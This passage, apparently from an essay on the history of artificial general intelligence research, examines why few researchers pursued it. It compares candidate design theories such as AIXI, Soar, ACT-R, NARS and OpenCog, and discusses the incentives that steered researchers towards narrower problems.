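The specialities became separate communities. Brooks, who helped to found two of them, counts at least twenty or thirty that broke away to set up journals and conferences with reviewers who knew the history of their problems. Computer vision alone has had thousands of researchers for decades. By 1996, building a whole mind was itself a speciality. Doyle and colleagues' *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence* (1996) listed ten areas of AI and put integrated architectures modelled on human cognition under the ninth, cognitive modelling.

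Brooks nevertheless believes that human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI in its first sixty years, and that all of them were ultimately interested in it. They worked with simulated blocks because they could make progress on that problem with the tools they had. "All" is surely too strong, since the engineers who maintained XCON were presumably interested in getting orders right, and Brooks is relying on long experience, not a survey. But if he is even roughly right, the shortage of direct work on general intelligence was not due to a lack of interest in the goal. Many people came to the field wanting to build a mind, then found that they could only work on narrower problems such as edge detection or parsing.

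### Did the parts add up?

There is a good argument that turning to narrow problems was sound science. Biologists studied digestion without waiting for a theory of life, and AI researchers who split up their problem got methods that people still use. Work on games led to tree search and some early forms of machine learning. Researchers working on the robot Shakey invented A*, now a standard algorithm, to find the shortest route.

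Self-driving cars are perhaps the best evidence that developing the parts first can work, though the cars are still narrow systems. After a decade and a half of separate research on sensors, perception, planning and control, DARPA returned to the problem in 2004 and offered a $1 million prize for driving 142 miles across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got further than nine miles. Eighteen months later, a Stanford team won a second race by completing a 132-mile course. The team used a fairly conventional overall design and credited much of its success to machine learning in the individual modules and to extensive testing.

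The usual citation on the other side is Newell (1972), *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the moon illusion, and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind works on things one at a time or in parallel. The individual experiments were excellent, but Newell doubted that thirty more years of them would add up to a theory of the mind. One remedy Newell suggested was to build a single program that could carry out many different experimental tasks.

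However, the paper is about experimental psychology, which Newell contrasted with AI. AI did seem to have "the ingredients of accumulation", since the robots were improving and new programs could do everything their predecessors did and more. So in 1972 Newell was, if anything, defending AI. His criticism fits the field better in later decades, when a new vision program no longer had to do anything that a language program could do.

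Brachman gave *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts* (2006) as an address while president of AAAI, the main American AI society. He described a common view that AI had been a unified field 25 years earlier and had since split into specialities with little interest in one another. He argued that if so, the field might be defeating its own purpose, because intelligence comes from many components working together, none of which is intelligent by itself.

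Brachman, Gunning and Burke illustrated this in 2020 with the example of assembling a desk from a kit. To notice that a drawer is going in upside down, you have to use what you know about desks to interpret what you see. A vision program built and tested in isolation has no way to use that knowledge.

Whether it was wise to split up the problem therefore depends on how much the parts of intelligence rely on one another. The desert race suggests that engineers can sometimes build good parts first and connect them later, while the Pilot's Associate suggests that even well-made parts can work against each other, but neither example settles the question for general intelligence. Working on the parts was probably right in the 1970s, when computers could barely process a photograph. It is harder to defend how few people were still checking by 2005 whether the parts would fit together.

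### Projects that kept the general aim

A few large projects kept trying to build general intelligence. Doug Lenat began Cyc in 1984, on the theory that programs were brittle because they lacked common sense. His staff wrote down everyday knowledge by hand in a formal language, such as the fact that people stay dead after they die. According to Wang, the team thought a general AI would need at least a million of these facts. They eventually entered many more than that but did not produce a general AI.

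Newell took up the remedy of one program for many tasks by developing the cognitive architecture Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s. Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts that he worked on it until his death in 1992. In the 1972 paper, he had chosen 1992 as the year to judge whether psychology had made cumulative progress.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was much larger. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason by logic, converse in ordinary language and interpret pictures. The project produced working parallel computers, but they could not hold such conversations, and cheaper conventional machines overtook them. The project is only a partial exception, because its planners were at least as interested in building a new generation of computers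 as in building a mind. It alarmed the US government, which responded with a billion-dollar computing programme that included the Pilot's Associate.

All three were unusually well protected from pressure for quick results. An industry consortium backed Cyc at first, a ministry paid for the Fifth Generation, and Newell had helped found the field and won a Turing Award. None of them produced a general intelligence, so other researchers had little reason to follow them.

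### The calls to return, 2004 to 2007

Several senior researchers used AAAI's 25th anniversary in 2005 and the Dartmouth workshop's 50th in 2006 to ask what had become of the original goal. *Getting Back to "The Very Idea"* (2005), an essay in AAAI's magazine, called specialisation "inevitable and in many ways healthy" but warned that it might be defeating the attempt to create a true synthetic intelligence. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, was more content with the past and thought that, because the field now had a comprehensive set of tools, architecture and integration were the natural next subjects.

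Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs they can do measures progress. Engineers could in principle pass the test by writing a separate program for every job, but Nilsson wanted them to build one system that started with a limited set of built-in abilities and could learn and be taught any of thousands of jobs.

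Bobrow (2005), in *AAAI: It's Time for Large-Scale Systems*, considered getting components to interact in larger systems the most important challenge in AI, but the aim was robust applications rather than a mind. Sloman expected researchers to disagree about methods, so he proposed that they describe in detail what a human-like system should be able to do, then work backwards to a series of milestones that everyone could accept as worthwhile. In 2006, AAAI's magazine devoted a special issue to reaching human-level intelligence through integrated systems.

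DARPA briefly funded work on general intelligence. Its programme on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) began in 2005 with the long-term goal "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem", according to Rutgers' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience*. Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) quotes DARPA's reasoning that engineers could already write specialised software for almost any well-defined problem, but that their systems still lacked the general, flexible learning of people. Eight teams spent the first phase designing architectures based on psychology and neuroscience. The University of Maryland's team, for example, wanted an agent with many of a child's abilities, so it gave the agent little knowledge to start with.

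The teams never built their designs under the programme. *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind* (Coughlin, 2007), published in the New Jersey *Star-Ledger* in March 2007, reported that the Pentagon had ended it. The first phase had cost $9.5 million and the second would have cost $50 million to $100 million, according to *DARPA Ends Brain Reverse Engineering Project* (2007), a summary of the newspaper's report. DARPA declined to explain the decision, and the suggestion that the second phase was too ambitious is speculation. Route Fifty still described that phase as under way in August, but Mueller (2010), who had helped design tests for the finished systems, confirms that DARPA cancelled the programme before anyone could use the tests.

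The same DARPA office had more success with a narrower project, the Personalized Assistant that Learns, which began in 2003. Its goal was an office assistant that could manage email, arrange meetings and improve with use. One of its two teams involved more than 400 researchers. Each year, the teams risked losing their funding if they failed a test of how much their system had improved after a week of learning. SRI, the successor to the Stanford Research Institute, later turned part of the work into Siri, which Apple bought. BICA's researchers kept the programme's name for symposia in 2008 and 2009, and then for a conference and a society in 2010.

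## What would a theory of how to build it have to supply, and what did the candidates lack?

The eight teams in DARPA's cancelled BICA programme each had to decide for themselves what a general system needs, because the field had no agreed design theory. A design theory is an account of which parts a general system needs, how they work together, and how to tell that a half-built one is on course. A builder would want six things from it:

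1. a specification of the goal, precise enough for two builders to agree on whether a finished system meets it
2. a list of parts
3. rules for how the parts interact, including what happens when they conflict
4. a learning mechanism, so that the system can acquire what its builders didn't put in
5. an estimate of the resources needed, such as computing power, data and labour
6. a test of whether a half-built system is on course

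Engineers in older fields usually have all of these except the learning mechanism, which they don't need. Airliner designers know how far the plane must fly, which parts it needs and roughly what it will cost, and they can test a model of the wing in a wind tunnel years before the first flight.

The best-known candidates for a theory of general intelligence supply only some of the six things such a theory needs. AIXI has an exact goal but almost no usable components. Cognitive architectures have detailed components, but their goals are vaguer, and nobody can say how far a given version is from a whole mind.

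### AIXI

With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial because a program could work through every possible game, but driving a car would still be hard. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) attributes this to the difficulty of defining the driving problem, and thinks that nobody had properly defined the problem of AI either. He proposes AIXI as a definition of the AI problem. He first set out the theory in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

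AIXI is an agent that acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. It starts with no knowledge of its environment, only the assumption that some computer program could simulate it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in one line, which looks like this in slightly simplified notation:

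*aₖ* = argmax(*aₖ*) Σ(*oₖrₖ*) … max(*aₘ*) Σ(*oₘrₘ*) [*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*] Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

- *q* is a program that might be the environment. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, together with the possible future under consideration.
- ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits. The weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) halves with every extra bit, so simple explanations count for more than complicated ones.
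- *rₖ* + … + *rₘ* is the total reward from the present cycle, *k*, to the last one, *m*.
- Each Σ over *o* and *r* averages over what the environment might do next, and each max picks the agent's best action at that point. They alternate because the agent and the environment take turns.
- argmax means "the action that gives the highest total".

A small example shows how this works. Suppose an agent can pull a left or a right lever, and only three programs could be its environment. (In reality AIXI includes infinitely many, and most would be far longer.)

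| Program | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 bits | 1/32 |

The agent pulls the left lever twice and gets a reward of 1 each time. That rules out program A. B and C both fit, and since B has four times the weight of C, the agent gives B a probability of 80% and C 20%.

If the agent has one pull left, it should pull the left lever, which pays 1 for certain. The right lever pays 4 with a probability of 20%, or 0.8 on average. If the agent has two pulls left, it should try the right lever first. There is a 20% chance that it gets 4 and can then get 4 again. Otherwise it gets nothing and goes back to the left lever for 1. The average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, more than the 2 from pulling left twice. The agent explores without being programmed to be curious, when it has enough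 time left to use what it might learn. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that it stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

### Why nobody can run it

Doing this calculation in full requires knowing which of all possible programs reproduce the agent's history. Running them would not always settle this, because some programs run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify every such program. A short program that has run for a year without producing the next output might produce it tomorrow, and it would have a large weight because it is short.

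Running the programs for longer doesn't guarantee that they will eventually settle on the right answer. A quantity is limit-computable if some procedure eventually settles on its right value, even though nobody can tell when it has done so. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that AIXI as usually defined is not. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and calculation may never reveal whether they are tied or differ by a tiny amount. Leike and Hutter showed that an agent within a small margin of the best is limit-computable. They think an ideal that isn't limit-computable would be useless as a guide to practical research, so by their own standard the approximate version is more relevant than the exact one.

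Hutter's earlier remedy was AIXItl, which uses only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. Every program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward, and the algorithm takes the action with the highest estimate. It first searches all proofs up to a certain length and admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their reward.

There are about 2^*l* binary programs of up to *l* bits, and each may take *t* steps, so choosing one action takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. A program of 100 bits is about as long as a dozen typed characters. With *l* = 100 and *t* = 1,000, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need tens of millions of years to choose one action. A computer twice as fast could handle programs one bit longer in the same time. The search for proofs adds to this time and usually takes much longer, because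 a proof about a program tends to be longer than the program.

This is a resource estimate, which few other candidates have, but it mainly shows that nobody should build AIXItl. Hutter conceded in 2003 that "we seem to have transferred the AI problem just to a different level". He still thought that reducing the problem to one of computation was a real achievement. That seems fair as mathematics, but for a builder, finding a fast enough method was most of the problem to begin with.

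### The Legg-Hutter measure

A builder who can't run AIXI might still use the theory to measure other systems. Shane Legg worked out such a measure with Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define the intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ(*μ*) 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(π, *μ*)

Here *μ* is an environment, and the sum covers every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. *V*(π, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments again get more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score.

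Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A specialist gets the full reward of 1 in the most complex and nothing in the others, so it scores 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A mediocre generalist gets 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, so it scores 0.6/4 + 0.4/8 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.2. The generalist is about 200 times as intelligent by this measure. *Universal Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, which only plays chess, and ranks it below a crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation. The crude program ranks higher because it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

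This ordering matches the ordinary distinction between narrow and general systems and puts them all on one scale. But nobody can compute the scores, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. *Universal Intelligence* explicitly offers a definition and not a practical test. A tester could try an agent on a sample of environments, but the result would depend on the sample.

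The measure also may not match what builders want. Genewein and colleagues mention the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong target for a system that has to be useful in ours. Legg and Hutter were themselves unsure how people would score. Because much of the human brain deals with input from human senses, they wondered whether people might do no better than some machine-learning algorithms in other kinds of environments. If so, a system could reach the human score and still be unable to do most human jobs.

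Even the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent needs qualification. Hutter gives an example in which the agent's first action is to choose one of two doors. One leads to "heaven", with full reward ever after, and the other to "hell", with none. The left door leads to heaven in one version of this world and to hell in the other. An agent with no information has to guess, so no agent does well in both. Hutter therefore used a weaker standard, Pareto optimality: no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proved that in this setting every agent meets that standard, including one that acts at random. AIXI still gets the highest reward on average if environments are weighted as in its formula. But those weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, and with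 some languages AIXI does badly.

The theory also treats the agent as separate from its environment. AIXI considers only computable environments and isn't computable itself, so it can't represent a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a version for agents that are part of the world and may meet others like themselves. This fixes the definition of what to build, but it doesn't help much with designing the components.

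Around 2010, Joel Veness, Hutter and others wrote a program that approximates AIXI. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without anyone giving it the rules. Hutter thought in 2012 that this answered the complaint that AIXI was only a theory. But larger versions didn't follow, and fourteen years later Genewein and colleagues, who include both Hutter and Legg, wrote that practical algorithms that scale up remain elusive. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately tell an engineer how to build a combustion engine, and accept that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. They think it may help to explain why training a large model to predict text works so well, but they call that argument incomplete.

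### Soar

Cognitive architectures start from the parts. Soar descends from the General Problem Solver, and it keeps the idea of choosing actions, which it calls operators, to get from the present state to a goal. It has a working memory for the current situation and long-term memories for rules, facts and past experiences. *CogRec* (2025), which describes a recommendation system built on Soar, divides each decision cycle into five phases. For a delivery robot that has to take a parcel upstairs, one cycle might go like this:

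1. Input: the sensors put the robot's surroundings into working memory, including the lift and the stairs.
2. Propose: every rule that fits the situation fires at once. One proposes taking the lift and another proposes taking the stairs.
3. Select: further rules compare the proposals. If one of them prefers the lift for heavy parcels, Soar selects the lift.
4. Apply: the rules for using the lift add a command to working memory, such as pressing the call button.
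5. Output: the command goes to the motors, and the next cycle begins.

If Soar has no rule for choosing between the lift and the stairs, it reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate, a smaller problem of choosing between the two, and runs the same cycle on that. The robot might retrieve a memory of the lift being out of order and conclude that the stairs are better. Soar works back through the reasoning to find which facts the conclusion depended on, and stores a new rule that links them directly to the conclusion. Next time, the robot will choose the stairs without an impasse. Soar's developers call this chunking. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) likens it to a program that updates its own source code.

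Soar has a list of parts, precise rules for how they interact and a way to learn. It mainly lacks a supply of knowledge. Chunking mostly stores permanently what the agent could already work out, and the robot couldn't have resolved its impasse without a relevant memory or some rules for estimating journey times. People can write more rules or teach the agent, as in *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (1995). But Soar includes no estimate of how much knowledge a general intelligence would need. Cyc's developers made such an estimate and exceeded it, but they did not get a general AI.

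Engineers have recently begun to fill this gap with language models. In *CogRec*, Soar queries a language model when it reaches an impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language. If this works well, it will be because language models have the broad knowledge that Soar's own mechanisms never acquired.

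### ACT-R

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has similar parts but a different purpose. Its users build models of how people perform particular tasks and compare them with experimental results. Working memory consists of a fixed set of buffers, including one for the current goal and one for a fact just retrieved. A rule that matches the buffers can change one of them, request a fact from memory or start a movement. Only one rule fires at a time, and in models of human behaviour each takes about 50 milliseconds.

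Whether ACT-R can retrieve a fact depends partly on how recently and how often it has used it. The standard formula for this base-level activation is:

*B* = ln(*t*₁^(−*d*) + *t*₂^(−*d*) + … + *tₙ*^(−*d*))

Each *t* is the time in seconds since one use of the fact, and *d* is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. Suppose you met someone at a party and heard their name 100, 25 and 4 seconds ago. With *d* = 0.5, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age, so the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8, and *B* is about −0.22. If you don't hear the name for another five minutes, the three ages become 400, 325 and 304 seconds. The sum falls to about 0.16 and *B* to about −1.8. In ACT-R, retrieval time rises in proportion to *e*^(−*B*), so recalling the name would now take about five times as long, if you could recall it at all. (The full model also adds the effect of context and some random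 noise.)

Few theories of the mind make predictions as specific as ACT-R's, which psychologists can check by timing people. This lets researchers test the theory before it is complete, but only one task at a time. A model that reproduces how fast people forget names may be a correct account of that kind of memory, but researchers still wouldn't know how much of the mind it leaves out.

The list of parts isn't final either. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) notes that many ACT-R agents include extra modules for their particular task, such as special buffers for the intermediate steps of understanding a sentence. If each new ability might require a new module, a builder can't tell from the architecture alone what a general system would contain.

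### A standard model of the mind

Kotseruba and Tsotsos covered 84 cognitive architectures, of an estimated several hundred, in *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016). Forty-nine of the 84 were still under active development. The architectures drew on fields ranging from neuroscience to psychoanalysis. After forty years, so many competing designs probably means that researchers had no good way to rule designs out, although such variety can be healthy in a young field.

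In 2017, John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom tried to write down what the field agreed on. They called the result a "standard model of the mind", after the standard model in physics, and people now usually call it the Common Model of Cognition. It has five components: perception, motor control, working memory, a procedural memory for skills and a declarative memory for facts. The components communicate mainly through working memory. In each cycle the system selects one action from procedural memory, and complex behaviour comes from long sequences of these cycles. It has no separate modules for planning or language. The connections between components are fixed, and learning changes only what the memories contain.

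This was a step towards an agreed parts list, but the authors based it mainly on three architectures they had worked on: Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, a newer system that Rosenbloom designed after helping to develop Soar. These systems are fairly similar, so agreement among their designers is weaker evidence than agreement among people who started from different ideas would be.

The model also had no agreed account of emotion, mental imagery or metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Five years later, Laird still reported no consensus on whether the basic unit of skill is a single rule, as in ACT-R, or a collection of rules, as in Soar. He also said the architectures might be missing, among other things, a sense of how much time has passed and the judgement that one nearly remembers something. Even when a component is in the model, people may not know how to build it well. For example,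 the model included perception without specifying how a system would recognise a lift.

Laird found that Soar and ACT-R were very similar overall, but that there was no straightforward way to convert a program written for one into a program for the other. He considered working memory perhaps their most fundamental difference. ACT-R's small set of buffers forces a model to repeatedly store and retrieve intermediate results, while Soar's working memory has no limit. Soar's design makes complex agents easier to build, but ACT-R's better matches the limits of human short-term memory. Research on the Common Model continues, for example in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026).

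### NARS and OpenCog

Wang designed NARS on the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or resources, which is almost the reverse of AIXI. He uses its single logic to explain learning and planning as well as reasoning. Each belief has a frequency, which is the share of the evidence in its favour, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence. New evidence can always change a belief. After the system has seen ten swans, nine of them white, its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.9 and, on the usual setting, a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. A hundred swans would raise the confidence to 0.99.

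The development plan for NARS has four stages, each with a more expressive logic than the last, so Wang's team can tell how much of the design it has finished. But progress through the stages doesn't show how capable the finished system will be. Because NARS is meant to work with whatever resources it has, the theory doesn't include an estimate of the computing power needed for human-level performance.

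OpenCog, a software platform from Goertzel and colleagues, has the opposite problem, with too many parts to judge separately. Its main design, OpenCogPrime, combines many methods and aims to cover every aspect of intelligence. The project's own description, reproduced by Wang, hypothesizes that a full implementation, tested on "a reasonably-sized distributed network", will reach human-level intelligence and eventually go beyond it. "Reasonably-sized" is too vague to budget for. The team began with simple characters in virtual worlds and a small humanoid robot. Because the design isn't yet complete, a character's poor performance doesn't count much against the hypothesis, and good performance is only weak evidence that the whole will work.

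| | Goal | Parts and interaction | Learning | Resources | Test when half-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Exact, though open to dispute | An ideal predictor and planner | Drops programs that don't fit the evidence | Infinite, or about *t* × 2^*l* steps per action for AIXItl | Defined, but nobody can compute it |
| Soar | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Detailed | Chunking and several others | No estimate for a general system | One task at a time |
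| ACT-R | To explain and reproduce human thinking | Detailed, with additions for some tasks | New rules, and changes in activation | No estimate for a general system | Comparison with people, one task at a time |
| NARS | To adapt with too little knowledge and time | One logic with a memory and a control mechanism | Revises beliefs as evidence arrives | Whatever is available | Stages of the logic |
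| OpenCog | Human level and beyond | Many methods in one design | Several methods | "Reasonably-sized" | Little before the whole design is complete |

Voss and Jovanović similarly say that even projects dedicated to AGI seldom have an explicit theory that matches what AGI requires. They list a dozen or so required abilities, such as forming new concepts and unlearning old ones. They also think existing architectures are far too modular. Their list is a fuller specification than most, but someone would still have to work out which mechanisms produce these abilities.

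### Five different targets

The candidates differ partly because their designers were trying to build different things. Wang distinguishes five targets, each of which copies a different aspect of human intelligence.

| Target | What the builder tries to reproduce | Wang's examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The workings of the brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of the cortex | Some biological details may be impossible or pointless to copy |
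| Behaviour | The way people act and talk | ChatGPT | The same is true of some psychological and social details |
| Capability | The ability to solve hard practical problems | AlphaGo; Watson, IBM's quiz program | No particular problem defines intelligence, and special solutions don't generalise |
| Function | Abilities such as memory, planning and learning | Soar | Existing techniques are hard to combine |
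| Principle | Some general rule of rational action | AIXI, NARS | One theory may not cover everything |

Forgetting shows how these targets conflict. Hutter counts AIXI's perfect memory of its whole history as an advantage. An ACT-R model that remembered everything would be a failure, because people forget. Soar lies in between. Its learned rules take effect after a single experience, which is useful in a working agent, but Laird reports that researchers had to change this to model closely how people acquire skills. Each group could succeed by its own standard and fail by another's, so one group's success gave the others little reason to change their approach.

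Researchers also disagree about the order of work. Wang describes three strategies:

- A hybrid strategy builds the separate functions first and connects them afterwards. Its main difficulty is that the pieces may be incompatible.
- An integrated strategy designs the architecture first and then the modules to fit it. The difficulty there is deciding how to divide up the mind and coordinate the pieces.
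- A unified strategy starts from one core technique and extends it. Whether it succeeds depends on how far the technique will stretch.

Wang sorts 13 current AGI projects by target and strategy. Seven are unified, six are integrated and none is hybrid, even though the hybrid strategy is the closest to what AI as a whole had been doing since the 1970s. This means that none of the projects was trying to connect separately developed pieces.

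The classification is rough, as Wang says, and some entries are debatable. For instance, Wang puts ChatGPT under behaviour, but OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which sounds more like capability.

Hutter thinks agreement on the target would have helped a great deal. He calls the lack of agreement on what intelligence is a key problem, perhaps *the* key problem, and compares AI to mathematics before set theory had accepted axioms. A shared definition would let people compare approaches and judge overall progress. But Wang's table suggests that researchers who agreed on the target would still have disagreed about the design. AIXI and NARS have the same type of target and the same strategy but start from opposite assumptions about resources. Soar and OpenCog also share a target and a strategy, yet neither team could have used much of the other's design.

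### Should anyone expect a single theory?

Minsky thought it was a mistake to look for a unified theory of intelligence. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he pictured a mind as a very large number of simple agents, none intelligent by itself. In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he described people as having many ways to think, along with processes that detect when one way is failing and switch to another. On this view, researchers had no unified theory because none exists, and they should instead collect mechanisms and learn how to manage them.

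Soar's history is some evidence for this, because its developers moved some way towards Minsky's picture despite their commitment to simplicity. For many years they tried to use as few mechanisms as possible, with a single learning mechanism and a single form of long-term memory. They later added reinforcement learning and separate memories for facts and events, because the original mechanisms couldn't capture all the knowledge they wanted without disrupting the agent's work.

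Hutter rejects in theory the common opinion that intelligence is many methods and a lot of knowledge combined in the right way, since AIXI fits on one line. In practice he partly agrees, because special-purpose methods would greatly reduce computation. He also takes seriously the possibility that evolution has stored so much useful information in human genes that a short, general algorithm would take too long to catch up. These are large concessions, because a builder always has limited time and computing power.

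However, Minsky argued against a single principle, which a design theory doesn't need. An airliner has no single principle either, but its designers know which parts it needs and how they fit together. Designers of a mind with many mechanisms would need more of this knowledge, because any two mechanisms might interfere with each other, and 100 mechanisms make 4,950 pairs. DARPA's Pilot's Associate had trouble with only five expert systems, which make ten pairs.

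A stronger objection to demanding a theory is that people have often built things before they understood them. Genewein and colleagues draw a comparison with thermodynamics, but the steam engine came before the theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Sadi Carnot didn't publish the beginnings of thermodynamics until 1824. For more than a century, engineers improved the engine mostly by trial and error.

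They could do this because anyone could measure how much water an engine raised for each bushel of coal, so a builder could tell whether a change had helped without knowing why. Developers of language models later found a similar test in scaling laws. The builders of Soar, NARS and OpenCog could measure how well a version did on a particular task, but could not tell whether it had brought them closer to general intelligence.

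## Why do a missing theory and slow results keep researchers away?

The steam engineers made progress without a theory, so the lack of a design theory doesn't by itself explain why so few researchers worked on general intelligence. Goertzel (2007) attributed the "distressingly little research" on systems that learn creatively and reflect on themselves to the difficulty of the work, which was harder in practice than narrow AI and harder mathematically than the theory of completely general systems. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the shortage either, since many researchers work on cancer, which is also hard.

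Without a design theory, AGI researchers couldn't easily divide the work into pieces that a student could finish. Partial success might not be visible, and reviewers and funders had no agreed measure of progress. A cancer researcher, by contrast, can study one protein and measure whether a drug shrinks a tumour. These difficulties made AGI results slower and less certain, which is a serious problem for anyone who needs publications to keep a job.

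### Pieces that a student can finish

A doctoral student needs a problem that can be finished in about five years. In machine translation, for example, a supervisor can suggest finding a better way to handle rare words. The student can test a method on standard texts within a few months, and others can add it to their own translation programs.

General intelligence has no such standard pieces. According to Wang, an AGI project typically consists of a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a formal model of the theory, and a program that implements the model. A student who starts from nothing has to produce all three. One who joins an existing project such as Soar can work on something smaller, like a better memory for past events, and finish it. But the result is mainly useful to other Soar users, because there are dozens of incompatible architectures and a good component built for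 one may be of little use in another.

*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) uses mathematical models to argue that, even if nobody sets out to discourage it, risky research may die out because of who trains the next generation. Conservative scientists can teach students to continue a successful project, but a risky success is often hard to repeat.

Suppose that every successful scientist trains two students, who go into the same kind of work. If 80% of the students in conservative work succeed, each scientist has 1.6 successful students on average, and about four successful descendants in the third generation. If only 30% succeed in risky work, the average is 0.6, and about 0.2 in the third generation. The conservative group is by then 19 times as large as the risky one, although they started at the same size. (The numbers are invented, and real students sometimes change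 fields.)

The paper also discusses a free-rider problem that the philosophers Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman described in 2015, in which each scientist would prefer that somebody else try the risky experiments. Anyone could use a design theory for AGI once somebody had published it, so an ambitious researcher might sensibly work on something else in the meantime. Wang's list of common objections to AGI research includes the claim that it is too early. Waiting can be good for an individual's career, but if everyone waits, nobody looks for the theory.

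### Parts that only work together

Suppose a general system works only if all ten of its parts work, and each part has an independent 80% chance of working. The whole system then has a 0.8¹⁰ chance, or about 11%. A student who spends five years perfecting one part raises this to only 13%. For the whole system to have an 80% chance, each part would need a chance of about 98%.

In this example, people can at least test each part separately. Goertzel argues that this may not be possible in a mind, because its parts help one another, an effect he calls cognitive synergy. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), he proposes that a general system has different mechanisms for different kinds of memory, such as facts, skills and experiences. A mechanism working alone soon has too many possibilities to search and needs the others to narrow them down.

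A robot that has to plan six steps, with ten possible actions at each, has a million plans to consider. If its memory of earlier attempts can rule out all but two actions at each step, only 64 plans remain. Someone who tested the planner and the memory separately would miss this improvement, because the planner would seem hopelessly slow and the memory would seem only to recall old attempts.

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, imagine a system that reaches human level with all ten of its components, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They also suppose that for any task, somebody can write a simpler special-purpose program that does better than the unfinished system. They call this combination "tricky cognitive synergy". If they are right, a team that is 60% finished will lose to narrow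 programs on every test, and its funders will see no sign that it is on course.

This argument is convenient for Goertzel, who leads OpenCog, because a team with a hopeless design would also lose on every test. Some evidence also counts against its strongest version. Human brains evolved from simpler ones that all had to be useful to their owners. Henry Molaison largely lost the ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still hold a conversation and score normally on intelligence tests. So at least one general intelligence can lose an important part and still work. It is more plausible that unfinished systems have some abilities, but fewer than the work put into them would suggest.

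### No agreed measure of progress

Goertzel (2008) thought it fairly easy to tell when someone had achieved human-level AGI, but much harder to assess incremental progress towards it. In a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel still called measures of partial progress controversial, although a robot graduating from university would be a reasonable test of human-level AGI. The Turing test also doesn't measure partial progress, since a machine either passes or fails. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) repeats a comparison by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, between AI research and a man who tries to reach the moon by climbing a tree and can report steady progress until he gets to the top.

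That paper's own solution is to measure how well a program compresses data, which means finding a short description of it. For example, "the even numbers up to 1,000" is much shorter than the list. A program's score is the level of complexity up to which it can solve every such problem. But the score depends on Hutter's theory, so it measures progress towards AGI only for people who already accept that theory. Someone working on Soar, for example, would have little reason to care about it.

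Members of the AGI community tried to agree on a shared set of milestones. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) chose a practical goal to measure progress against and described test scenarios, such as learning to play unfamiliar video games. A slide in *Measuring the Progress of AI Benchmark Problems* (Adjodah and Hadley, 2015) includes a quotation about the difficulty of starting with "neither a well defined starting point nor a commonly agreed upon target result". Even an agreed set of scenarios wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a team can usually pass any one of them with a program written just for that scenario.

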